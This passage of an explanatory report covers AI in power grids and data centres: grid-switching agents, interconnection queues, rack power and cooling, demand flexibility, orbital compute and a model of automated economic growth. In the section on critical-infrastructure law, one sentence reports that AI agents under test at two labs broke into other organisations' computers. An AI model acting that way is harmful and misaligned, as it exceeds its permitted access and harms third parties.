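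*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a much harder contest held in 2020. Agents ran a larger grid for a week at a time. They could choose from more than 70,000 switch changes, or pay to change the output of power stations. They could test a move in the simulator before making it, but could not see future demand or faults. A line that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected, and the run ended as soon as any customer lost power.

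An agent scored 0 if it did no better than one that never acted, and 80 if it finished the week. Points above 80 were for cutting costs, and no agent earned any. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won both tracks, scoring 59 on the one where an opponent cut heavily loaded lines and 51 on the one where the mix of power sources changed. On the first track, all agents failed in the same nine of the 24 test weeks, almost all of them in winter, when demand was high. On the second, all agents failed in the same seven weeks, each with renewables at 27% or more of the mix.

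The successful agents relied on much more than machine learning. All the top teams cut the list of possible moves to 1,000 or fewer and tested the most promising ones in the simulator before choosing. They also followed simple rules, such as doing nothing while no line was near its limit. The runner-up on the second track used no machine learning. Its program simulated 200 well-chosen switch changes and scored 49, two points behind Baidu.

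Later agents did better but remained unreliable. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) reports that even the best failed more than 30% of the competitions' test scenarios. Most successful entries still acted only in dangerous situations and combined expert rules, learning and simulation, according to *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025).

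*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports the best recent result, from an agent that adapts the search method of the game-playing program AlphaZero. When a power line reaches 98% of its limit, the agent simulates up to 250 continuations and picks a move that keeps the grid running. On average it survived 98.4% of a 28-day test, compared with 91.8% for the best agent without such a search and 10.5% for doing nothing. The 98.4% is slightly optimistic because it averages the best point of each of four training runs. The agent also needed about 40 million training steps, compared with 100,000 for its closest rival.

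This test used the small grid from 2019, which has only 203 distinct switch changes, so it is weak evidence about national grids with thousands of substations. A version of the agent whose search had no learned guidance still kept the grid running for 90% of the period, so most of the performance came from trying out moves in an accurate simulator. In a control room, the simulator would have to rely on imperfect measurements, and if it was wrong about the state of the grid, the agent's checks would be wrong too.

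### Why operators keep the decision

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, surveyed grid operators in 13 countries, including China, France, Japan and the United States. IEA (2025) reports that 23% used AI in real-time operation, compared with 54% in planning the grid's development and nearly 70% in maintaining equipment and planning its operation. In control rooms, AI mostly forecasts demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Some operators avoid using it there or allow it only as an assistant. AI therefore at most proposes actions, and people still check, approve and carry out each one. Marot and colleagues also wanted to develop assistants for operators rather than a fully autonomous system.

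A power grid is harder to hand over to AI than the chemical plants where learned controllers already move valves. In those plants, an interlock can stop the process if the AI makes a mistake. A grid also has automatic protection, which disconnects overloaded lines, but the power then shifts to other lines and may overload them too. Many large blackouts spread this way, so this protection can make an AI's mistake worse. Operators also can't shut down the whole grid as a safety measure, because that would cause a blackout.

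Regulations also require operators to report why they made particular decisions, and the IEA says current AI systems cannot explain their own logic well enough to write these reports. A language model could now write a fluent report, but the text might not describe how the system actually reached its decision. An agent that searches in a simulator has an advantage because it can save the alternatives it tried and the overloads it predicted. US reliability standards also require grid operators to staff their control rooms with certified people, so a fully autonomous control room would require a rule change.

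Most grid operators have also been slow to adopt dynamic line rating, which has a good record and does not require AI. It measures how much power a line can carry in current conditions, whereas operators usually rely on a fixed limit. Wind and cold weather cool the wire and let it carry more. The IEA says that lines can typically carry 20–30% above their fixed limit for about 90% of the year. Operators have little to gain from using this capacity, because regulators rarely reward them for using existing lines better and would blame them for a blackout.

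#### The law on AI in critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. Suppliers must manage the systems' risks, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee and override them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027. A program that switched lines to prevent overloads would probably count as a safety component, while one that only read connection applications probably would not. The law does not forbid an autonomous controller, but the oversight duty favours systems that leave the last decision to an operator.

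OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. This obvious argument for keeping agents away from grid controls does not appear in the best-known grid decisions of the following months. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) lists the concerns behind that state's restrictions as grid reliability and security, household bills and water. PJM, the largest US grid operator, cited an incident from July 2026 when it proposed new rules in November, but those rules concern whether data centres stay connected during a disturbance, since supply suddenly exceeds demand if many of them drop off at once. The IEA had warned in April, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that AI could make cyberattacks on energy systems easier and more powerful.

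### Studying new connections

A power station or large factory must go through a connection study before it can connect to the grid. Planners add the project to a computer model of the grid and remove each line, transformer and generator in turn to see what would overload. They repeat this for different conditions, which at PJM include the summer peak, the winter peak and a period of light demand. A grid with 10,000 of these components would need 30,000 simulations to cover the three cases, which a computer can manage.

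The harder problem is that projects affect one another. Suppose three wind farms need the same $60 million upgrade and each agrees to pay $20 million. If one withdraws, the other two owe $30 million each. If the second then withdraws because it can't afford that, the third must pay the full $60 million. Planners must redo the study after each withdrawal, so faster software is valuable mainly because it lets them repeat the study quickly. It could also let developers see their likely costs before they apply.

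The best evidence of time saved comes from the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. It took two years to study a large group of projects by hand. According to Utility Dive, federal energy commissioner David Rosner said that software from the company Pearl Street reproduced the study in ten days with largely similar results. Part of the two years would have gone to collecting data and waiting for developers to decide, which software would not shorten. Rosner also described the product as automation software, so the result is weak evidence of what AI in particular can do.

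PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. In April 2025, it announced a partnership with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet. Google promised in *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid* that processing times for grid connection applications would fall significantly and new capacity would come online "far faster". The first tool, HyperQ, reads applications, checks them against the requirements and flags errors. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* says HyperQ takes minutes to do work that normally takes weeks, even on applications of 6,000 pages.

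PJM has not yet measured how much time HyperQ saves overall. *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) says PJM will evaluate it during the current round of studies, which will take one to two years. If checking applications took four weeks of an 18-month process, eliminating that step would shorten the process by about 5%.

Changing the rules may save more time. In November 2026 PJM asked federal regulators to approve a process that would study large users and new power stations together in 12 months, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). PJM says this should be twice as fast as the current process, mainly because one full study would replace three. It expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027.

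The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, is training AI permitting tools on more than 28,000 documents from nearly 3,000 environmental reviews, according to the IEA. Some grid operators also use AI for longer-term planning. Chile's operator uses AI to run simulations, which lets it compare more scenarios for new investment, and KEPCO in South Korea uses AI to choose sites. None of these projects has a published measure of the time saved.

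### Who is waiting to connect

An interconnection queue is the list of power plants and large users waiting for permission to connect to a grid. PJM's latest round began with 811 applications from power projects, of which it accepted 715 with a combined capacity of 201.5 gigawatts (GW). Almost a hundred of those dropped out in the eight weeks before the first study began on 28 September, leaving 617 projects with nearly 169 GW, according to PJM Inside Lines' *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026).

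Texas has a longer queue, mostly of data centres that want to use power. In August 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had an estimated 474 GW of requests (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. In response, ERCOT postponed its first group study of large users, called Batch Zero, and paused approvals to switch on data centres of 75 MW or more. Projects could lose access to the grid if they did not disclose their owners, finances and water use (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*).

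Abbott extended the restrictions on 21 September by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The permit halt ended in mid-November. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* notes that the pause on grid connections did not end with it, and no public notice had lifted it by 28 November. ERCOT's reports on the audit were due on 10 December, a week before the state's utility commissioners planned to discuss them. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that officials had also warned that the pause could affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast.

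In September, while the group study was on hold, ERCOT sorted the larger requests into three groups.

| ERCOT's group | Projects | Demand (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| First tier, accepted conditionally | 204 | 66.4 |
| Second tier, still to be studied | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

The groups add up to 496.5 GW, slightly more than the August estimate, and ERCOT excluded about 60% of that. The first tier alone equals more than 70% of the state's record demand. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the utility commission, had said in June that much of the requested demand would never arrive. Better simulation would not have removed those requests, because whether a developer will build depends on land, money and customers. Grid operators test this by requiring deposits and proof that the developer controls the site, as PJM now does.

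### What faster analysis cannot shorten

In October 2026 PJM accepted the first three projects on a new fast track, two battery sites and an upgrade to a gas power station. Applications had opened on 31 July, so the decision took ten weeks at most. The projects will start operating in mid-2029, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Accepts First Expedited Interconnection Track Projects* (2026). An instant decision would have shortened the three years from application to operation by only about 7%.

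PJM's older projects suggest that this is a general problem. Projects totaling another 51 GW of generation have signed connection agreements, but many are not under construction or are waiting for state permits and equipment.

| Step | Recent timescale | What faster software could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an application | weeks by hand | nearly all of it |
| Connection study | one to two years at PJM | calculations and repeat studies, but not developers' decisions |
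| Permits | often several years | writing and reading documents, but not hearings or appeals |
| New transmission line | four to eight years in advanced economies | design work, but little of the construction |
| Transformers and cables | waits doubled in the three years to 2025 | almost nothing |
| Gas turbines | long waits, and orders rose 70% in 2025 | almost nothing |

The timescales for lines and equipment come from the IEA, which estimated in 2025 that grid problems could delay about 20% of planned data centre projects. The waits have probably grown since. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, published in 2026, says supplies of turbines and transformers tightened further over the past year. Some developers now build their own gas power stations to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but these need turbines too.

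AI could shorten the waits for equipment only by helping factories make more of it. Grid planners could more quickly increase the power carried by existing lines. A line that safely carries 25% more power needs no new transformer order, land or hearing. The switching agents and dynamic line rating would be most useful here, because they could replace some construction instead of just speeding up the paperwork before it.

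AI could also lead to a modest redesign of generators. Rules often require a generator to be rated up to 25% above what its turbine can deliver, as a reserve for disturbances, but most power stations use only a few percentage points of that margin. The IEA suggests that AI could work out how much margin each site needs. A 400 MW turbine that now has to drive a 500 megavolt-ampere generator might then need a smaller, cheaper one. Engineers and regulators would first have to agree to change the rules.

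### What the IEA thinks AI could save

The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates savings for 2035 in its Widespread Adoption Case. The case covers only existing uses of AI, scaled up from real examples. It assumes that the industry overcomes most current barriers, such as missing data, a lack of skills and unhelpful regulation, so the savings are an estimate of what is possible, not a forecast.

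In power stations, the IEA puts the saving at up to $110 billion a year, which has three parts of similar size:

- Operating and maintenance costs fall by up to 10%, which saves about $40 billion.
- Coal and gas plants produce 6–8% more electricity from the same fuel, which saves about $40 billion.
- All power stations last four years longer, which saves up to $35 billion a year in payments for new ones.

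The first part looks too high. The IEA assumes that 80% of these costs are fixed and fall by 5%, while the other 20% vary with output and fall by 10%. The total saving is then 6%, not 10%. If $40 billion corresponds to 10%, the stated assumptions support only about $24 billion. The third part includes keeping 170 GW of coal plants open longer, so some of the savings would come with extra emissions.

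The IEA estimates that remote sensors and AI-based management could unlock up to 175 GW of extra capacity in existing power lines. According to an IEA article in RiEnergia, this may exceed the growth in data centres' power needs up to 2030. Dynamic line rating, which uses such sensors, works without AI, so operators can gain some of the 175 GW by installing the sensors alone.

The IEA's 2026 update estimates that AI could save more than 13 exajoules a year across the whole economy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy use. It also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1–4% in the same year. The two percentages have slightly different bases, but are close enough that growth could cancel the whole saving, even if energy companies adopted every use of AI that the IEA counted. Energy companies are still far from adopting them all, and those the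 IEA surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier.

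## Energy supply for AI data centres

A data centre is one or more buildings full of computers. The largest now train and run AI models, and one site can use as much electricity as a large city. People go there mainly to install, repair and guard the equipment, so the machines' heat, voltage and power swings determine most of the design. AI data centres are therefore the clearest current example of infrastructure shaped by machine constraints, although human engineers designed nearly all of it.

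Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November the computers at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, could draw 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, could draw 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The ranking is uncertain because one estimate in five is off by a factor of more than 1.4. These figures exclude cooling. With Epoch AI's standard allowances added, Colossus 2 would need about 1,300 MW at its peak and New Carlisle about 1,240 MW.

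### Why the racks need liquid and high voltage

The computers stand in racks, cabinets about two metres tall. AI chips work best in large groups that constantly exchange data over copper cables. Fast signals fade within a short length of copper, so designers pack the chips close together. From Nvidia's Hopper chips to its Blackwell chips, power per chip rose by 75% but power per rack rose 3.4 times, according to Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, puts the power supply of earlier racks at up to 145 kilowatts (kW) and that of the new Vera Rubin racks at 330 kW. The generation after that will reach 570 kW.

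Nearly all of this power turns into heat. Removing 330 kW from a rack with air that warms by 15°C would take about 18 cubic metres of air a second, a 50 km/h wind through the front of the cabinet. Water that warms by the same amount would need to flow at only about five litres a second, so builders now run cooling pipes to the chips.

The low voltage inside server racks is also a problem. Today's racks use 54 volts, and at that voltage a one-megawatt rack would need about 18,500 amps, because current equals power divided by voltage. At 800 volts it would need 1,250 amps, and the same copper would lose about 1/220 as much energy as heat. Nvidia estimates that the 54-volt rack would need up to 200 kilograms of copper bars, and that its power supplies would leave no room for the chips.

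Today, power usually arrives as alternating current (AC), passes through a transformer and a backup system, and becomes direct current (DC) only inside the rack. Nvidia says this chain can waste more than 10% of the electricity. In the new design, one large converter turns the grid's AC into 800-volt DC for the whole building.

Few sites will work that way soon, because AC is still the default. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* describes a cabinet, due in the second half of 2026, that stands beside the computers and converts a building's existing AC to 800-volt DC. Units that supply a whole row are due in 2027. Owners of AC buildings have a reason to keep them because they have already paid for them, as owners of line-shaft factories had in 1910.

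Human safety still imposes some limits. Alternating current drops to zero many times a second, which helps to put out an electric arc. Direct current does not, so a technician who pulled out a live 800-volt DC cable could create a dangerous arc. Nvidia's connectors therefore cut the power if a plug works loose, and regulators are still developing rules for DC equipment.

Engineers at Nvidia, Google and Microsoft developed the 800-volt design with equipment makers. AI had a clearer role in designing some of the chips, such as Google's, than in designing the rooms and wiring around them.

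### Why the load swings

When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. Nvidia says a rack can jump from about 30% of its maximum power to 100% and back within milliseconds. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts the change in a whole site's power use at tens to hundreds of megawatts a second when the chips start a job, save their progress or recover from a fault.

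Regular swings in a data centre's power demand can disrupt the grid more than larger, irregular ones. The generators on a grid rock slightly against one another, typically between once every several seconds and twice a second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) examines training loads that rise and fall in a steady rhythm. If this rhythm matches that of the generators, small changes in demand can build up into larger oscillations.

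Designers smooth the load with storage. Each 18.3 kW power supply in Nvidia's first 800-volt cabinets holds 1,200 joules, enough to cover its full output for about 0.07 seconds. Longer swings need batteries at the site. A battery covering a 300 MW surge for ten seconds would deliver less than one megawatt-hour but need the power rating of a medium-sized power station.

### Colossus 2 and power made on site

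Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was called xAI when it bought the site. The company bought a million-square-foot warehouse on 7 March 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*. The later figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

| Date | What had changed | Computer power (MW) | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 119 chillers in place | none yet | not estimated |
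| October 2025 | batteries and gas turbines connected, first 110,000 chips running | 239 | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | first array of large outdoor coolers working | 490 | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | at least 220,000 more chips | 946 | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | third building finished | 1,531 | $58.0 billion |

The company saved time by reusing a warehouse. The parts suited to the new machines are mostly outside, where rows of fans and chillers reject the heat. Epoch AI can estimate a site's power by measuring this cooling equipment in satellite images.

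SpaceXAI also made its own electricity. It installed gas turbines at a former Duke Energy power plant across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, and ran power lines to the data centre. Epoch AI suggests that the company may have chosen Mississippi for faster approval. SpaceXAI had already generated its own power at Colossus 1, its first Memphis site, which started up four months after the first mobile generators arrived, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. By May 2025 Colossus 1 was drawing 150 MW from the grid, so the generators there were a temporary supply until grid power arrived. New transmission lines usually take years, as the last section described.

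Chips cost so much that an owner who already has them would rather pay double for electricity than wait for grid power. If the $35.8 billion at Colossus 2 has to be recovered over five years, each day costs almost $20 million. Running the site at full power takes about 32,000 megawatt-hours a day. If grid electricity cost $50 per megawatt-hour and power from the company's own turbines cost $100, using the turbines would add $1.6 million a day.

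Gas turbines have drawbacks besides price. When demand swings by 300 MW on a 100,000 MW grid, many generators each change their output slightly, but on a separate 1,000 MW system the same swing is 30% of total output. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) finds that these swings make simple turbines alone a poor choice, and proposes combining gas turbines with batteries.

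The turbines that are quickest to install also tend to burn more fuel. Natural gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat. At 40% efficiency, simple turbines supplying 1,000 MW would emit about 4.4 million tonnes a year. Combined-cycle plants, which also use the exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine, can reach 60% and would emit 2.9 million. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, an account in the independent newsletter Measured AI, links the lawsuits over Colossus to the decision to generate power on site.

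Solar panels need no fuel, but even in a sunny place they produce on average only about a quarter of their rated output. To supply 1,000 MW around the clock, an owner would need about 4,000 MW of panels, covering roughly 80 square kilometres, and enough batteries for about 14 hours of darkness. Cloudy weeks would still require a backup, so many owners will keep their gas turbines and use solar to burn less gas. Google buys clean power, but its electricity use and emissions still reached records last year because its AI equipment grew faster than its efficiency, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

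### Cutting power on request

A data centre could also get connected sooner by promising to use less power when the grid is short of it. Planners normally assume that a data centre will need its full power even when the grid is most strained, so they require enough lines and power stations to meet that demand.

Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues tested this on 256 Nvidia chips in a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona (*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, 2025). In a task set by the local utilities for two peak periods in May 2025, the cluster had to cut its power by 25% over 15 minutes, stay there for three hours and return over another 15 minutes without overshooting its earlier level.

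Software from Emerald AI, the startup where most of the researchers work, could lower the power limit on a chip, pause a job after saving its progress, or give a job fewer chips. Each job had a label for how much it could slow down over three to six hours, from not at all to 50%. Before the events, the team measured how each job's speed depended on its power, and a simulator used these measurements to choose the cuts. The simulator's power predictions were off by about 4.5%. The cluster met both targets, and none of the 212 jobs in 33 experiments slowed by more than its label allowed.

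The result depends on the mix of jobs. In one of the four mixes, 14 of the 32 servers ran work that could not be slowed. If all the servers drew equal power, the other 18 would have had to cut theirs by 44%. A site that mostly answers users' questions in real time would have less power it could cut. The trial was also small. At their usual limit of 400 watts each, its 256 chips draw about 100 kW, so the cut was about 25 kW.

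*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in London, which was harder than the earlier one but no larger. The trial ran 96 newer chips drawing 130 kW for five days, while the British grid company National Grid and an American research institute sent 22 requests to adjust power use, some without warning. The software did not know in advance which jobs would start or finish. In a replay of a 2019 lightning strike, it cut power by about 30% in 40 seconds, and in other tests it held cuts of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours. The researchers also moved 10% of a model's live requests from Virginia to Illinois while the Virginia utility was near its winter peak. Moving requests this way could help with work that cannot slow down, provided the other region has spare chips.

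Neither trial covered a whole data centre, so full-size sites still need testing. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists further pilots in California and Virginia, and Google's announcement that it had signed up 1,000 MW of flexible data centre demand. Cutting the power is harder than signing a contract, although Google's size makes the commitment a serious one.

Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that up to 100,000 MW of new data centres could connect in the United States with little new construction if each cut its power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. That is 2.3% of the year, not far less than 1% as they state. The lost computing would still be small, about the same as shutting the whole site for two days a year. If accepting these cuts let a data centre connect a month earlier, the cuts would take about 14 years to cancel out the computing gained.

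In both trials, people set the size of the power cut and decided which computing jobs had priority, and the software chose how to meet the target. Neither trial required rebuilding anything, but the software could still change the physical network if grid companies come to trust data centres' promises to cut power use, because planners could then build fewer lines for each new site.

### AI that runs the cooling

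Google has the longest record of letting AI manage a data centre's machinery. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently a site would run under different pump speeds and temperatures. Other networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system would not recommend anything unsafe. Operators decided whether to carry out the recommendations.

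DeepMind reported that its AI's recommendations cut cooling energy by 40% at a working data centre. This reduced the site's total overhead, meaning all the electricity that does not reach the computers, by 15%. If overhead started at 12% of what the computers used, the 15% cut would lower the site's total consumption by only 1.6%. The company measured the 40% itself by switching the recommendations on and off.

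Operators found the advice useful but tiring to carry out. In 2018 Google let the software control cooling directly at several sites (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Every five minutes the system read the sensors, compared billions of possible actions and discarded those whose effects it could not predict with confidence. It checked its choice against the operators' limits, and the site's control system checked it again before acting. Operators could return to the old rules at any time. Energy savings compared with the period before AI control grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. This was less than the 40% saving in 2016, perhaps partly because Google had deliberately kept the limits narrow.

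Mustafa Suleyman, then head of applied AI at DeepMind, told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that he knew of no earlier autonomous industrial control system on the scale of Google's AI for data centre cooling (*Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*). The software operated the cooling, while people still chose the goal, the limits and the equipment.

#### The trial in two buildings

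The best public test of the method took place outside data centres. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted Google's algorithm to control the machines that chill water for a university campus and for a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The existing controller, provided by the building-controls supplier Trane, followed fixed rules.

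The AI and the old rules ran on alternate days for three months. The researchers excluded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and similar demand for cooling. The AI used about 9% less energy than the old rules on the campus and 13% less in the other building. Trane had tuned the old rules before the test, so they were a stronger baseline than the rules in an average building.

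The AI had to obey 59 safety limits on its own settings, and the software never considered a setting outside them. Another 24 limits applied to results the AI could only predict, such as later water temperatures and flows. Every five minutes it drew up about 100,000 allowed combinations of settings, removed those that might break a limit on the results, and usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. When the prediction was uncertain, it assumed a worse result. The AI and the old rules both sometimes broke these 24 limits, about equally often. If no safe action remained, control went back to the old rules, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

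The old controller had rarely changed some settings, so the AI could learn little from its records about what those settings did. The first models predicted energy use quite well without using the settings at all. The engineers caught this by comparing what they knew of the equipment with a model's predictions for specific changes, such as making the chilled water half a degree warmer. Some of the managers' limits also contradicted one another, leaving the AI with no permitted action. Sensors drifted, and chillers lost efficiency as dirt built up inside them.

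The AI saved the least energy when the weather was hot and cooling demand was high, probably because the equipment was already running near its maximum and the AI had few options to choose from. A data centre full of training chips may save less for the same reason. The trial ended in autumn, so savings over a full year could be lower.

#### What is in use now

Since 2021, Meta has used a learned controller to set the airflow in its data halls. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that the controller cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% in one pilot region. It is unclear how much Google still relies on its own learned cooling system, since the fullest public account dates from 2018. Much of the research on learned cooling concerns air-cooled halls, as *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026)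 points out, while new AI sites use liquid cooling.

Phaidra (2026), a company that Jim Gao co-founded after leading DeepMind's energy team, sells a controller for liquid cooling. A conventional controller responds only once the liquid warms up, three to five minutes after the chips start work. Phaidra's software monitors the electricity going into the racks and adjusts the cooling in under ten seconds. In tests on working clusters at Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave, it made temperature spikes 75 to 80% smaller than under well-tuned conventional control. CoreWeave plans to use it across its liquid-cooled sites. These figures are Phaidra's own, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings of this kind are not always comparable and may not predict results at other sites.

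Smaller temperature spikes in the coolant could eventually mean that new data centres need fewer chillers. If the coolant overshoots its target by 1°C instead of 5°C, operators can supply it 4°C warmer without overheating the chips, so the chillers use less power. Phaidra says its next step is to use the power saved for more computing.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid by putting data centres in space, where solar panels in a suitable orbit get nearly constant sunlight. Apart from small tests, these are still proposals. SpaceX has asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data centre satellites. Starcloud, a startup, has asked for up to 88,000 and Blue Origin for 51,600, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). Google hopes to launch its first satellites with AI chips as early as 2027.

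Musk predicted in October 2025 that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes his reasoning that a million tonnes of satellites a year, each tonne supporting 100 kW, would add 100,000 MW annually. At 100 tonnes per rocket, this would take 10,000 launches a year, or 27 a day.

The cost of orbital data centres depends heavily on launch prices. At Musk's figure of 100 kW per tonne, each kilowatt requires launching 10 kilograms. At $200 per kilogram and a life of five years, the launch would cost $400 a year, about the same as a year of electricity on the ground at five cents per kilowatt-hour. At ten times that launch price, it would cost $4,000 a year. Google's study, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), also treats about $200 per kilogram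 as the price at which launch costs become comparable to electricity costs on the ground.

Heat is harder to remove in orbit than on the ground because a satellite has no air or water to carry it away and must radiate it instead. A perfectly radiating flat panel at 60°C gives off about 1.4 kW per square metre from its two faces, so one 330 kW rack would need about 240 square metres of panel, ignoring the heat the panel absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes to save weight by spreading the chips across the backs of the solar panels, so that each panel also radiates its own heat. Thousands of these panels would form a 16 MW satellite with no aisles, doors or lights for people. This design too came from human engineers.

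*Orbital Data Centers* (2026) concludes that data-centre satellites are feasible but not automatically competitive. To compete, they would have to be light, shed their heat, keep up a fast enough link to the ground and last long enough, all at the same time. Technicians can replace failed chips in a data centre on the ground, but a chip that failed in orbit would probably stay broken until the satellite burned up. If satellites lasted five years, a fleet of 100,000 MW would need 20,000 MW of replacements every year to stay the same size.

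## A calculation of how fast an automated economy could grow

Factories, grids and data centres depend on things made elsewhere, such as transformers, gas turbines and chips. If machines did all the work of making those too, shortages of them could ease as fast as the machines multiplied. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its physical output in about a year using 2017 production methods. It could take perhaps half that time if owners redesigned production to no longer accommodate human workers.

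### Input-output tables and the maximum growth rate

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of its product. The latest detailed US table covers 398 industries in 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. An industry's purchases and equipment per unit of output make up its *production recipe*. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points.

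Suppose an economy has two industries, steel and machines, and nothing in it wears out. Making $1 of machines uses up $0.50 of steel. Each $1 of yearly output requires $0.50 of machinery in the machine industry and $1.50 in the steel industry. Making $100 of machines a year therefore requires $50 of machinery to build them and $75 of machinery to make the $50 of steel they use. This $125 stock produces $100 of new machinery a year, or 80% of its own value. If the owners continuously reinvest all of it in the same proportions, the stock grows at a rate of 80% a year and doubles in about ten months (ln 2 / 0.8 ≈ 0.87 years).

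This is the *maximum growth rate*, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it for any number of industries. In Binder's version, the rate g solves

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry, A holds the industries' purchases from one another, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B the equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output. The solution also gives the mix of industries that grows fastest, which contains no restaurants or clothes shops because their output doesn't help build anything.

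New machinery also takes time to start work. If the delay is half a year, the machines that start today come from an economy that was e^(−0.5g) times its present size. The growth rate in the two-industry example then satisfies g = 0.8·e^(−0.5g), which gives about 0.59, and the doubling time rises from ten months to fourteen. A delay reduces growth by a larger proportion when growth is faster. If the machinery were twice as productive, the rate would rise by 65%, to 0.98, whereas without the delay it would double.

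### About a year to double

Binder starts with free labour and then adds one cost at a time. "Day and night" means that every plant runs around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, except during maintenance.

| Included in the calculation | Growth rate at today's operating hours | Growth rate, day and night | Doubling time, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months |
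| Plus robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Plus construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Plus consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months |

The central case assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and that a $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, can do the thinking for more than a hundred workers. If robots cost ten times as much and each worker's job needs ten times as much computing, the day-and-night rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and doubling takes 18 months. Binder's later essay says that a tenfold increase would not change the growth rate significantly, which seems inconsistent with his own table. The tenfold case easily covers robots as slow as those at ZhaoFeng, which take 2.5 times as long as a person and so cost 2.5 times as much per task.

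Faster growth uses up the best deposits, so each tonne of metal needs more equipment. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. This lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is a harder limit, because building enough equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate.

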